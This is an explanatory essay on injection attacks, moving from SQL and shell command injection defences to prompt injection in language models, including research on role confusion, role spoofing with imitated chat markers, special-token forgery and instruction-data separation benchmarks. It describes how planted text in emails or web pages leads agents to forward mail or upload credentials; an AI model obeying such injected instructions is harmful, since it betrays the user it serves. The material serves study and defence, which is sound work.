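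Python has had a type for this purpose, `LiteralString`, since version 3.11, released in 2022. A type checker is a tool that examines source code without running it. It treats a string written in the source code as a `LiteralString`, and also any string that the program builds entirely from such strings. Text from a form, file or network connection is an ordinary `str`. If a library declares that its queries must be of type `LiteralString`, the checker accepts the first of these calls and reports an error for the second:

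```
execute("SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=?", [name])

execute("SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='" + name + "'", [])
```

The program can still assemble queries, for example by adding `" ORDER BY cardtype"` when a customer ticks a box, because the programmer wrote that text too. The type records roughly the same information as Su and Wassermann's markers, which is what text came from outside, but the checker works this out before the program runs and so adds nothing to the running time. Python does not enforce the declaration when the program runs, so the protection depends on developers using a checker and acting on its errors.

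Template strings, which arrived with Python 3.14 in October 2025, address the reason programmers paste text together in the first place: it is easy to write and read. Python already had f-strings, in which `f"... uname={name}"` inserts the name at once and produces an ordinary string. Nothing in the result shows where the name begins or ends. With a `t` in place of the `f`, the same notation produces an object that keeps the fixed text and the inserted values apart:

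```
t"SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname={name} AND cardtype={card}"
```

A database library can take this object, put placeholders between the pieces of fixed text and bind the values to them. The programmer writes code that looks like pasting values into a string, but gets a parameterized query.

Safety depends on how the library processes the template. A badly written library could join the pieces into one string, and a library for web pages has to treat the values differently from a library for SQL. If a library accepts both templates and ordinary strings, a programmer who types `f` instead of `t` gets no error, and the query is open to injection. If the library declares the ordinary strings as `LiteralString`, a type checker will reject an f-string that contains a visitor's text.

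Google's engineers built the restriction into the company's own libraries. Their query functions take a special type, such as `TrustedSQLString` in Go, instead of an ordinary string. A program creates a value of this type from text written in its source code or by combining existing values of the type. In Go, the function that creates a trusted string declares its argument with a type that code outside the library can't name. The compiler automatically converts a constant to that type, but not a variable, so a program that tries to pass a visitor's text doesn't compile.

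Some old programs and unusual queries can't meet this rule, so the libraries provide explicit conversions that skip the check. Reviewers can find every use of these conversions by searching for the function's name. With the type in place, they can concentrate on the conversions and on the small library that enforces the rule, instead of checking every query in the program for mistakes. Google uses similar types for web pages, where `SafeHtml` stands for text that a browser can display without running anything a visitor supplied.

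### Where the separation stops

A placeholder can stand for a value, but many programs also let users choose a table, a column or a sort order. PostgreSQL illustrates the difference in its guide to PL/pgSQL, a language for writing functions that run inside the database. Suppose a function has a variable called `foo` and contains this command:

```
INSERT INTO foo (foo) VALUES (foo(foo));
```

The first `foo` has to be a table, the second a column and the third a function, and only the last can be the variable. Substitution can insert data into a command but can't change which tables, columns or functions the command refers to.

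In January 2025, a PostgreSQL user reported as a bug that the database treated a column name supplied as a parameter as the string `'colname'`. A reply on the project's bug mailing list explained that "Structure must be known at parse time." When the engine parses a query, it has to check that the table exists and has the column, and determine the column's data type. It can't do this for a name that arrives later.

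Binding a column name as a parameter doesn't always cause an error. If a program sends SQLite `ORDER BY ?` and binds the string `price`, SQLite sorts every row by the same constant and returns the rows in no useful order. A programmer may then paste the requested column name into the query text, which reopens the query to injection. The safe solution is to check the visitor's choice against a fixed list and reject anything not on it. The program then adds `ORDER BY price` or `ORDER BY name` from its own source code, so the visitor selects a clause but doesn't write any of it.

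Lists of values also need some care, because each placeholder holds only one value. A program that looks up three documents has to generate `IN (?, ?, ?)` and bind each number separately. The same restriction stops customers of the music service from requesting extra songs. If the template has a single placeholder for the new song, `83, 43, 23` counts as one value and yields at most one song. The document site generates as many placeholders as it needs. Each programmer sets the intended limit in the template, so a single rule about the form of the input no longer has to suit both sites.

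#### Data that comes back later

Separation applies to one query at a time. Suppose someone registers with the user name `admin'--`. The site escapes the quote or binds the name as a parameter, and the database correctly stores the name with one quote. Months later the user changes the password. The program reads the name from its own database, assumes that it is safe and pastes it into another query:

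```
UPDATE users SET password='new' WHERE uname='admin'--'
```

The stored quote ends the string, and the two hyphens comment out the last quote, so the attacker has set the administrator's password. This is a second-order attack, which Su and Wassermann cite as a way around escaping. The query that stored the name was correct, but the program needed to keep code and data apart again when it used the name in the second query.

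Su and Wassermann also describe a harder case, an application that lets people save search conditions under a label and share them. A malicious user saves `val = 1; DROP TABLE users` with an innocent label, and another user later selects it. Passing the saved text as a parameter would disable the feature, because a search condition is code. The program could check that the text is a single condition, which would exclude the `DROP TABLE` command, or it could offer a form with menus and build the condition itself.

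#### Arguments that the receiving program interprets

An argument vector delivers each string intact, but the receiving program still interprets it. Unix programs usually treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. If an uploaded file is called `--version` and its name is passed to GNU `wc`, the program prints its version number instead of counting lines. The archiving program GNU `tar` has a more dangerous option, `--checkpoint-action`, which can run a command while `tar` works. A website that passes the names of uploaded files to `tar` may therefore let a visitor run commands, even if the website itself never starts a shell.

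By convention, the argument `--` marks the end of the options, so `["wc", "-l", "--", name]` makes `wc` treat the name as a file. Adding `./` before the name, as in `./--version`, also works because the argument no longer starts with a hyphen. Both methods depend on the receiving program, since some programs don't follow the `--` convention and some take arguments that aren't file names, where `./` doesn't help.

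On Windows, the system call that starts a program, `CreateProcess`, takes the whole command line as one string, and the new program splits it into arguments. Most programs use the same rules for this, but nothing requires them to. A language's library that offers an argument vector on Windows therefore has to escape the arguments with quotes and backslashes and join them into one string. This works only if the new program splits the string the way the library expects.

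Passing arguments as a list doesn't always protect batch files, which are scripts for the Windows command shell. `CreateProcess` starts that shell to run them, and the shell splits the command line by different rules from most programs. In April 2024 Rust's developers announced that an attacker who controlled a batch file's arguments could run other commands, even if the calling program had passed those arguments as a list. Libraries in several other languages had similar flaws. Rust's developers couldn't find a form of escaping that worked in every case, so Rust's standard library now returns an error when it can't pass an argument safely.

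#### Interpreters behind interpreters

An argument vector can still lead to injection if the program that receives it passes the strings to an interpreter. For example, given the vector `["ssh", "server", "wc", "-l", name]`, `ssh` joins the last three strings with spaces and sends the result to a shell on another computer. That shell parses the result, so a semicolon in the file name starts a new command, even though the local program correctly passed the name as a separate argument.

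Databases can contain a second interpreter in the same way. A program may call a stored function with a properly bound value, and the function may paste that value into a new command and run it. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a function has to build its command as a string if it needs to choose the table while it runs. An operator can also have its own small language. SQL's `LIKE` compares text with a pattern in which `%` matches any sequence of characters, so a visitor who enters `%` in a search box may get every row, even if the query uses a placeholder.

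Web browsers are the most common case. A site can store a visitor's comment through a correct parameterized query and then paste it into a web page. If the comment contains a script, the next visitor's browser runs it with access to that visitor's session. To prevent this attack, called cross-site scripting, the site needs a separate defence when it builds the page.

### How common the attacks still are

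David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the attack is "now rarely seen in websites". The article gives no figures for this, but the explanation is plausible, since modern web frameworks parameterize queries by default.

SQL injection ranks second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third the year before, which seems to contradict this account. This well-known ranking comes from MITRE, a non-profit that maintains catalogues of software flaws for the US government. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks weaknesses by the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and the order changes considerably. In the table, OS command injection means injection into operating system commands, as in the shell examples,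 and code injection means input that a program runs as code in a programming language.

| Weakness | Rank in the 2025 Top 25 | Exploited flaws counted in the Top 25 | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 4 | Below 10 |
| OS command injection | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Code injection | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Other command injection | 23 | 2 | Below 10 |

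The Top 25 is based on CVE records, which describe publicly disclosed flaws in software. MITRE scores a weakness by how many records it caused and how severe those flaws were on average. A flaw in a plugin with a hundred users adds as much to the count as one in a program that runs on millions of machines. The list also covers few flaws in websites that organizations build for their own use, because those flaws seldom receive a CVE record. David C's remark is about what people find on websites, so SQL injection can be rare there and still be common among the flaws that researchers report in software products.

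SQL injection's rise to second place is weak evidence that the problem is growing. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of SQL injection records grew by almost 1,000. But the total number of CVE records in the dataset also grew, to 39,080, and publishers named the underlying weakness in 67% of records, up from 53% a year earlier. Some of the additional SQL injection records may therefore reflect better labelling. MITRE also stopped merging specific weaknesses into broader ones, which moved several entries up or down the list for reasons unrelated to security.

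The ranking of exploited flaws uses 182 records from a catalogue kept by CISA. It reflects what attackers do more closely, though MITRE cautions that it may omit some kinds of attack that are hard to detect. Attackers may also prefer flaws that let them run code, which would help explain why OS command injection ranks first while SQL injection falls outside the top ten. CISA (2024) issued an alert about OS command injection that July, after attackers used such flaws to run code on devices at the edge of organizations' networks.

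A small number of exploited flaws can do a lot of damage. The SQL injection alert of March 2024 came after attacks on a single file-transfer product had affected thousands of organizations. That October, *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), nonbinding guidance from CISA and the FBI, called it dangerous to put user input directly into SQL queries or operating system commands in products for critical infrastructure.

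The 2025 ranking, published that December, is still the latest. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) lists no successor up to 28 October 2026.

Neither ranking separates flaws where the programmer used no protection from flaws where a protection failed. In the two alerts, CISA and the FBI attribute SQL injection to developers who mix queries with user-supplied data, and CISA describes OS command injection as long preventable by clearly separating input from the command. By that account, these flaws persist mostly because programmers still often paste input into commands.

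## How a language model receives instructions and data

Programmers also pasted input into instructions for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 accepted a single string, called a prompt, and continued it. A programmer could build a translation service by writing "Translate the following text from English to French:" and appending the customer's text. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which the text included an instruction to ignore the directions and output a certain phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when the programmer's part of the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

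A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because of the parallel with SQL injection. Willison compared a SQL query built by joining strings with its parameterized version and wished for something similar in GPT-3, with one parameter for instructions and others for data that the model would treat differently. Niel Thiart pointed out that one OpenAI model already took an instruction and an input separately, but instructions hidden in the input still worked. Four days after the first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) of knowing how to beat SQL injection but having "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 Willison added to the first post that parameterized prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

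Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022, shortly before it had a name, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

### From messages to the next token

Today's chat models accept instructions and data as separate messages. When the email assistant has just opened the message from someone who wants to meet, the software around the model holds a list of four messages: the developer's instructions with the list of tools, the user's request, the model's call to the tool that reads mail, and the tool's result, which contains the email. Each message has a role: system, user, assistant or tool. At this stage, the email is as separate from the instructions as a value is from a query before a program inserts it.

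The model takes one sequence of tokens, so the software has to flatten the list of messages. It uses a chat template, a fixed pattern that differs from model to model. In a typical template, each message consists of an opening marker, the name of the role, the text and a closing marker. The opening marker and the role name together form a role tag.

A tokenizer then replaces the text with numbers, one for each token. Suppose the email contains the exact characters of a closing marker, followed by the characters that open a user's message. If the tokenizer converts them into the real markers, the sender has ended the tool's message early and can continue writing as the user. An attacker does the same thing in SQL by using a quote to close a string early.

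Developers can prevent this forgery by reserving the markers' numbers for the template, but many programs fail to do so. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The marker that opens the assistant's turn is token 32001, but the same characters become six other tokens when the tokenizer treats them as ordinary text. Willison credits the explanation to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection. A widely used library from the company Hugging Face has had a setting for the safe behaviour since August 2023, but programmers have to turn it on.

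With that setting, the boundary is stronger than the one SQLCHECK created with random markers, because no text in an email can produce a reserved token, even if the attacker knows the marker's exact text.

Next, the model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. It uses the same table of embeddings for the whole context, so if the user writes "forward" and the email also contains "forward", both words start with the same vector, apart from any information about their position. At this point, nothing in a single word's vector shows who wrote it.

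The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the vector at every position by adding a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this mixture according to who wrote the tokens:

mixture = Σ (trusted tokens *j*) *a*ⱼ*Wh*ⱼ + Σ (untrusted tokens *j*) *a*ⱼ*Wh*ⱼ

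Here *h*ⱼ is the vector at token *j*, *W* is a table of numbers fixed in training, and *a*ⱼ is the weight that the layer gives to token *j*. The layer calculates the weights from the vectors. In a standard model every weight is above zero, and the same *W* applies to the user's words and the stranger's. The layer processes the role tag in the same way. Since the email comes after its tag, attention can carry information from the tag into the vectors of the email's words. Training may produce a model that uses this information to give the email little influence over the choice of tools, but no step of the calculation requires the model to do so.

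After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from these scores. If all goes well, the next few tokens form a call to the calendar tool. If the model instead follows an order in the email to forward mail, the tokens form a call to the tool that sends mail. In both cases, the software that runs the tools receives a correctly written call.

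### What binding does and a role tag does not

The table follows a value into a parameterized query and an email into the assistant's context.

| | Parameterized query | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the operations | The parser compiles the query before any value arrives | No step compiles the request; the model computes each token from the whole context |
| Delivering the data | The program puts the value into a slot | The template puts the email between reserved tokens |
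| Forging the boundary | Impossible, because the parser never reads the value | Impossible, if the tokenizer never turns the email's text into reserved tokens |
| Processing the data | Byte-code compares the value with a column | The layers that process the request also process the email |
| What the data can change | Which rows match | Any later token, including the choice of tool and its arguments |

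A placeholder in a parameterized query and a chat template both set a boundary that the data cannot forge, but only the placeholder ensures that the operation is fixed before the data arrives. A string bound to a placeholder is also an inert, self-contained value, whereas the effect of a sentence in an email depends on what the model reading it learned in training.

The lack of a guaranteed separation between instructions and data is closely tied to what makes the assistant useful. The user asked it to answer the email without saying how, so it has to use the email's contents to decide what to do. If the sender proposes a meeting, the assistant needs the calendar, and if the sender asks for a phone number, it needs the address book. A legitimate proposal influences the model's next token through the same mechanism as a forged instruction.

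David C concludes from this difference that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous. Security professionals who know web applications often assume that the two are similar, and may expect a fix like parameterized queries. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. A database has separate notions of an instruction and of data, but inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable, as SQL injection is.

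The argument is sound with respect to guarantees. But reserved tokens give a model a distinction between instructions and data, which it could have learned to act on. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models have learned this.

### What happens to role tags inside the model

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes to measure the effect of role tags. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vector at one token and estimates a property of the text. In ordinary conversations, text in user tags also reads like something a user would write. A probe trained on them might therefore learn to detect the style instead of the tags, and would reveal little about the tags' effect.

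To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took neutral passages from large collections of text and made five versions of each, tagged as system, user, tool, the model's answer and the model's reasoning. (Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the template gives that reasoning its own tag.) Because the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tag changed the vectors. For each model, 250 passages in five versions gave about 1.28 million tokens. The trained probe takes the vector at any token and returns a probability for each role.

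They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Without any tags, the average was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Since the probe had learned only from tags, the result suggests that writing in the style of reasoning changes the vectors in much the same way as the reasoning tag does.

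A single conversation is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in 200 conversations with four open-weight models. When they put users' messages into tool tags, the words still scored 76% to 88% as user text and less than 20% as tool output. A forged request in an email is also written like a user's message but placed inside tool tags. The tags did have some effect. On gpt-oss-20b, users' messages scored 99.7% as user text in the correct tags and 87.6% in tool tags.

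Position in the context can also outweigh a tag. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens after the start. The message scored about 5% as system text, while untagged words near the beginning scored close to 100%.

The scores also predicted which attacks would succeed. In 1,000 trials, an agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a file of simulated credentials. The order stayed the same while the text around it varied. Ye and colleagues grouped the trials by how strongly the order scored as user text. The agent carried out the order in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose nearly steadily in between. The surrounding text might have affected the score and the outcome separately, so the trend alone does not prove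 that one caused the other. But the score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text suggested. All the trials used the same model, which is small by current standards.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted version of the role probes on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They measured how well several internal signals separate attacks from harmless prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For attacks that succeeded, the role score reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. A measure of how far attention had shifted away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89, and scored 0.69 and 0.64 on failed ones. These results support the link between role confusion and attack success,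 but suggest that the role score is not the best indicator of success.

#### Information that the model has but does not use

Models represent something close to a boundary between roles, so Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that no such boundary exists in a model's internal representations. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same command, for example to add 24 and 76, either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarize, and varied whether the command had quotation marks. A probe could tell the two uses apart from the models' internal vectors, even when the quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. Given one example of each use, it ranked them correctly about 92% of the time. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

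A further experiment altered the vectors in Qwen-2.5-7B along the direction that separates instructions from data, to test when this distinction affects behaviour. In the layers tested from 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose, but in layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. The probe could detect the distinction in earlier layers than those where altering it changed the choice. The experiment is limited because the distinction came from the wording of the request and not from role tags. Also, a choice that responds to an artificial change need not depend on the same direction in normal use.

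Other studies found similar gaps between what a model's vectors contain and what the model does. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B before and after its training to follow instructions. In both versions, a probe on the first layer perfectly separated prompts that contained injections from ordinary questions, but the training lowered the share of injections the model followed from 65% to 28%. Gupta and Tembey cite a test of Qwen3-8B on 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model's output explicitly identified the risk, but its next action was not defensive.

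Trusted instructions can also have little effect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 17 models under 20 system prompts. A probe could identify the kind of system prompt a model had received at every layer. Prompts about persona or format changed the models' internal vectors considerably, but prompts about safety changed them no more than a minimal prompt did.

#### Imitations of a reserved token

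Reserved tokens should make the true role easy to find, because it always comes right after the latest real marker. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on the role given there. They put text into tool results that imitated the style and format of a user's message. The tokenizer correctly encoded the imitation markers entirely as ordinary tokens. In tasks the researchers designed, the imitations succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

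Another test used AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. A model may refuse some of its attack tasks even when the real user asks for them. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the request came from the user and 29.7% when it came from a tool result, a difference within the margin of error. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 34.8% and 22.0%.

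In these tests, the tools passed on the attacker's text unchanged. AgentDojo normally escapes special characters in tool results, and the attack did not work on Opus 5 in that format. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped quotes and line breaks, the attack worked again, at 84% of the rate for real requests. Escaping failed in the JSON test because it only changes how the text looks. A model may still respond to a marker with a few altered characters, whereas an SQL parser has an exact rule for what a doubled quote means.

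Edelman and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training data. In ordinary conversations, a message's style, visible format and reserved tokens all indicate the same role. A model can predict the role from any of them, so ordinary training doesn't teach it to favor the reserved tokens, which are the only cue attackers cannot forge. Different models seem to have learned to rely on different cues. When asked which message a passage came from, Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by content alone but often by false format, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content.

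### Does a theorem rule out a safe model?

In June 2026, Pant and colleagues published a mathematical proof meant to cover all future models, which tests of existing models can't do. They conclude that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented within any model that processes trusted and untrusted text through shared embeddings and has nothing that enforces a separation between them.

The proof concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u′* be two untrusted texts that mean the same but differ in form, such as a sentence in plain English and the same sentence in base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Let *C* be the probabilities that the model assigns to control decisions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. The property requires that

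*u* ≡ *u′* ⟹ *C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u′*)

In other words, the meaning of the untrusted text may affect the decision, but the way it is encoded may not. The argument then has three parts:

- **Origin.** Suppose a classifier has to decide from a vector whether the text behind it is trusted, and both cases are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two groups of vectors have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If they overlap, even the best classifier makes mistakes.
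- **Influence.** Untrusted text reaches the control decisions through attention.
- **Coverage.** The same meaning has endlessly many encodings. Training covers a finite number of them, so correct behaviour in training does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

#### The overlap assumption

The part of the proof about origin depends on whether the vectors overlap. Single embeddings do, because a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues found that, depending on the tokenizer, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But a model's decisions depend on vectors that have been through attention and contain information about the context. Pant and colleagues assume that these vectors overlap too. The formula gives an error rate above zero whenever there is overlap, so this part of the proof restates its assumption.

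They argue that a model with no overlap could not process user input in the same space as instructions, but this doesn't follow, because a model could record a text's origin in one coordinate of its vectors and use the others for everything else. Edelman and colleagues constructed a transformer, the standard type of language model, that does this. It has two layers and needs only twelve numbers per token. A role's name has the same embedding in a real tag as in the middle of an email. The first layer marks each role name that comes directly after a reserved token, and the second finds the most recent marked name. Edelman and colleagues proved that, for conversations up to any chosen length, this model always identifies the true role of the message it is answering, even if the message contains imitation tags. Shared embeddings therefore do not make confusion about roles inevitable. However,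 the model only identifies roles, and Edelman and colleagues chose its weights by hand and do not prove that training would produce them.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. In a standard transformer with random starting weights, trained by the usual method, different prompts lead to different vectors at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six real models, no two prompts produced the same vector. If reserved tokens mark who wrote each part of the context, changing who wrote a passage changes the tokens, and therefore the final vector. With exact arithmetic, the final vector would reveal the origin of every passage, and the overlap assumption would be false.

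Computers round numbers, and the proof does not cover models whose numbers are stored at lower precision to save memory. A difference between two vectors may also be too small or too complicated for the model to use. Something like the overlap assumption may therefore hold in practice, but it does not follow from the architecture, so it needs evidence from actual models.

The assumption is true of prompts like those for GPT-3 in 2022. If a program joins instructions and data without a reserved marker, a long instruction with a short text can produce the same sequence of tokens as a short instruction with a long text. No program could tell from the sequence alone who wrote which part. Pant and colleagues argue that markers don't help because they belong to the vocabulary and an attacker can include them. Their argument holds only if the tokenizer turns the attacker's text into reserved tokens.

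To support the assumption, they also compared the vectors of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B and found a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.61 to 0.91, depending on the layer. This statistic measures how much two groups differ, but it cannot show that the groups overlap, because groups that are close together but separate can also have a low value. They also compared two different kinds of text, while the question is what happens to the same text under different tags.

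#### What the proof establishes

The argument about coverage is correct, but it applies to any program whose behaviour is known only from tests. It shows that success on a finite set of examples does not guarantee success on the rest, but it does not show that the program will fail on any of them. In the last step of the proof, Pant and colleagues move from saying that a model "cannot guarantee" the same decision for two encodings to saying that the property fails for them. Their premises support only the weaker claim that training on examples cannot by itself provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterized query has by construction.

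The property also differs from what people usually mean by preventing prompt injection. Suppose the email assistant obeys every order it finds in an email, whether in English, French or base64. It satisfies the property because it makes the same decision for every encoding of the same meaning, yet it forwards the user's mail to strangers when an email tells it to. Another assistant might never obey such orders but be unable to read base64. It checks the calendar when a meeting proposal arrives in plain English but not when the same proposal arrives in base64, so it violates the property although no attack has succeeded. A parameterized query instead guarantees that no bound value can change the query's operations, whatever the value means and however it is encoded.

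Violations of the property can matter for security. Pant and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding a meaningless string to a harmful request made several models comply instead of refusing. When they tried five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, however, both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and wording of the replies, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not violate the property, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

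#### Architectures outside the theorem

Pant and colleagues exempt models that enforce the separation by design. One of the several designs they name processes trusted and untrusted text in separate networks that exchange only restricted kinds of information. The protection depends on the restriction. If the network that reads untrusted text can pass on only a date and a time, it can't relay an instruction to forward mail, but it could do so in a free-text summary.

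Another option is a mask that stops attention from carrying any information from untrusted text into control decisions. This would fully satisfy the property, because an email couldn't affect the decision at all, including through its encoding. But the assistant couldn't use the email to decide whether it needs the calendar.

They also exempt models that permanently mark every token's vector with its origin, and cite ASIDE, a design that gives instructions and data different embeddings. This exemption is harder to justify. A permanent mark keeps the origin available in every layer, which makes it easier to train a model to use that information. But it doesn't guarantee that later layers will treat the marked text as inert, or that they will respond the same way to every encoding of a sentence.

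The remaining exemption is for systems in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool may run. The model can still produce a call that forwards the user's mail to a stranger, but the call has no effect unless the outside program allows it. That program cannot rely on the model's output to establish who requested the action, because an injection could have altered that output too.

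## Training and redesigning models to tell instructions from data

Probes require access to a model's internal vectors, but a researcher can test for separation using only the model's output. The researcher puts the same sentence once among the instructions and once among the data, then compares the model's responses. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a formal definition and a large set of test cases.

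### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues treat a language model as a function *g* with two inputs, the first for instructions and the second for data. For each pair of inputs, *g* gives the probability of every possible output. Let *s* be a task, *d* the data for it, and *x* a stray instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*))]

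Here + joins two texts, *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. The model should only process the stray instruction *x* when it is part of the data, as in *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), but should carry it out when it is part of the instructions, as in *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*).

A model that simply joined its two inputs would process the same text in both cases and score zero. A database engine, by contrast, treats `OR 1=1` differently in the text of a query than in a bound value.

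Nobody can compute this score directly for a real model, because there are too many possible outputs and some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore pair each stray instruction with a witness, a word that almost certainly appears in the output if the model carries out the instruction and almost certainly doesn't if the model only processes it as data.

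In one of their cases, the model must classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. The text describes a product launch that customers met with indifference, and it ends with a request for the name of a group of crows, for which the witness is "murder". GPT-3.5 answered only "neutral", which counts as separation even though the classification is doubtful. GPT-4 correctly classified the text as negative but also answered the question about crows, which counts as a failure.

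The full set, SEP (short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), contains 9,160 cases. Zverev and colleagues chose 30 tasks by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them into 300 subtasks with matching instructions and data, and combined these with 100 handwritten pairs of stray instructions and witnesses. They then calculated two scores:

- **Separation** counts only the cases in which the witness appears when the stray instruction is among the instructions. It is the share of these in which the witness does not appear when the stray instruction is among the data.
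- **Utility** is the share of all cases in which the witness appears when the stray instruction is among the instructions.

None of the nine models tested had a dedicated input for data, so the instructions went in the system message and the data in the user's message. The table gives separation first and utility second, in percent. "Best prompt" means the most effective of several prompts that told the model which part to obey. "Fine-tuned" means the model was trained further on examples of the desired behaviour, which was possible only for the seven open-weight models.

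| Model | No defence | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 / 79.2 | 89.5 / 83.2 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9 / 46.7 | 56.9 / 46.7 | 96.4 / 64.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3 / 83.3 | 62.6 / 59.7 | 93.3 / 16.5 |
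| Starling-7B | 14.0 / 86.9 | 39.5 / 91.0 | 95.5 / 77.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | 30.0 / 50.4 | 36.3 / 63.1 | 96.1 / 40.7 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. At the time, a more capable model often separated instructions from data less well than a weaker one from the same family. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggled to do two tasks at once and so didn't follow the stray instruction, which means a high score can reflect a lack of ability.

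Fine-tuning raised the average separation of the open-weight models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Utility measures whether a model carries out an added instruction in the right place, so the trained models also ignored many legitimate instructions. GPT-4 with a good prompt scored well on both measures, but it may have had an advantage because it was used to help write the test. It still carried out hundreds of stray instructions that it should have treated as data.

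SEP also puts models at a disadvantage by placing data in the user's message, because developers train models to do what users ask. The larger limitation is that its stray instructions aren't designed to defeat a defence, so a good score doesn't show that a model can resist someone trying to mislead it. SEP reveals confusion in ordinary use, much as the space in a file name like `annual report.txt` can reveal a flaw in a shell command without any attack.

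### Marking the data in the prompt

The defence that takes the least work leaves the model unchanged and makes the data look different from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the system message describes the marking and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text.

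- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the document with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text.
- **Encoding** converts the document into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

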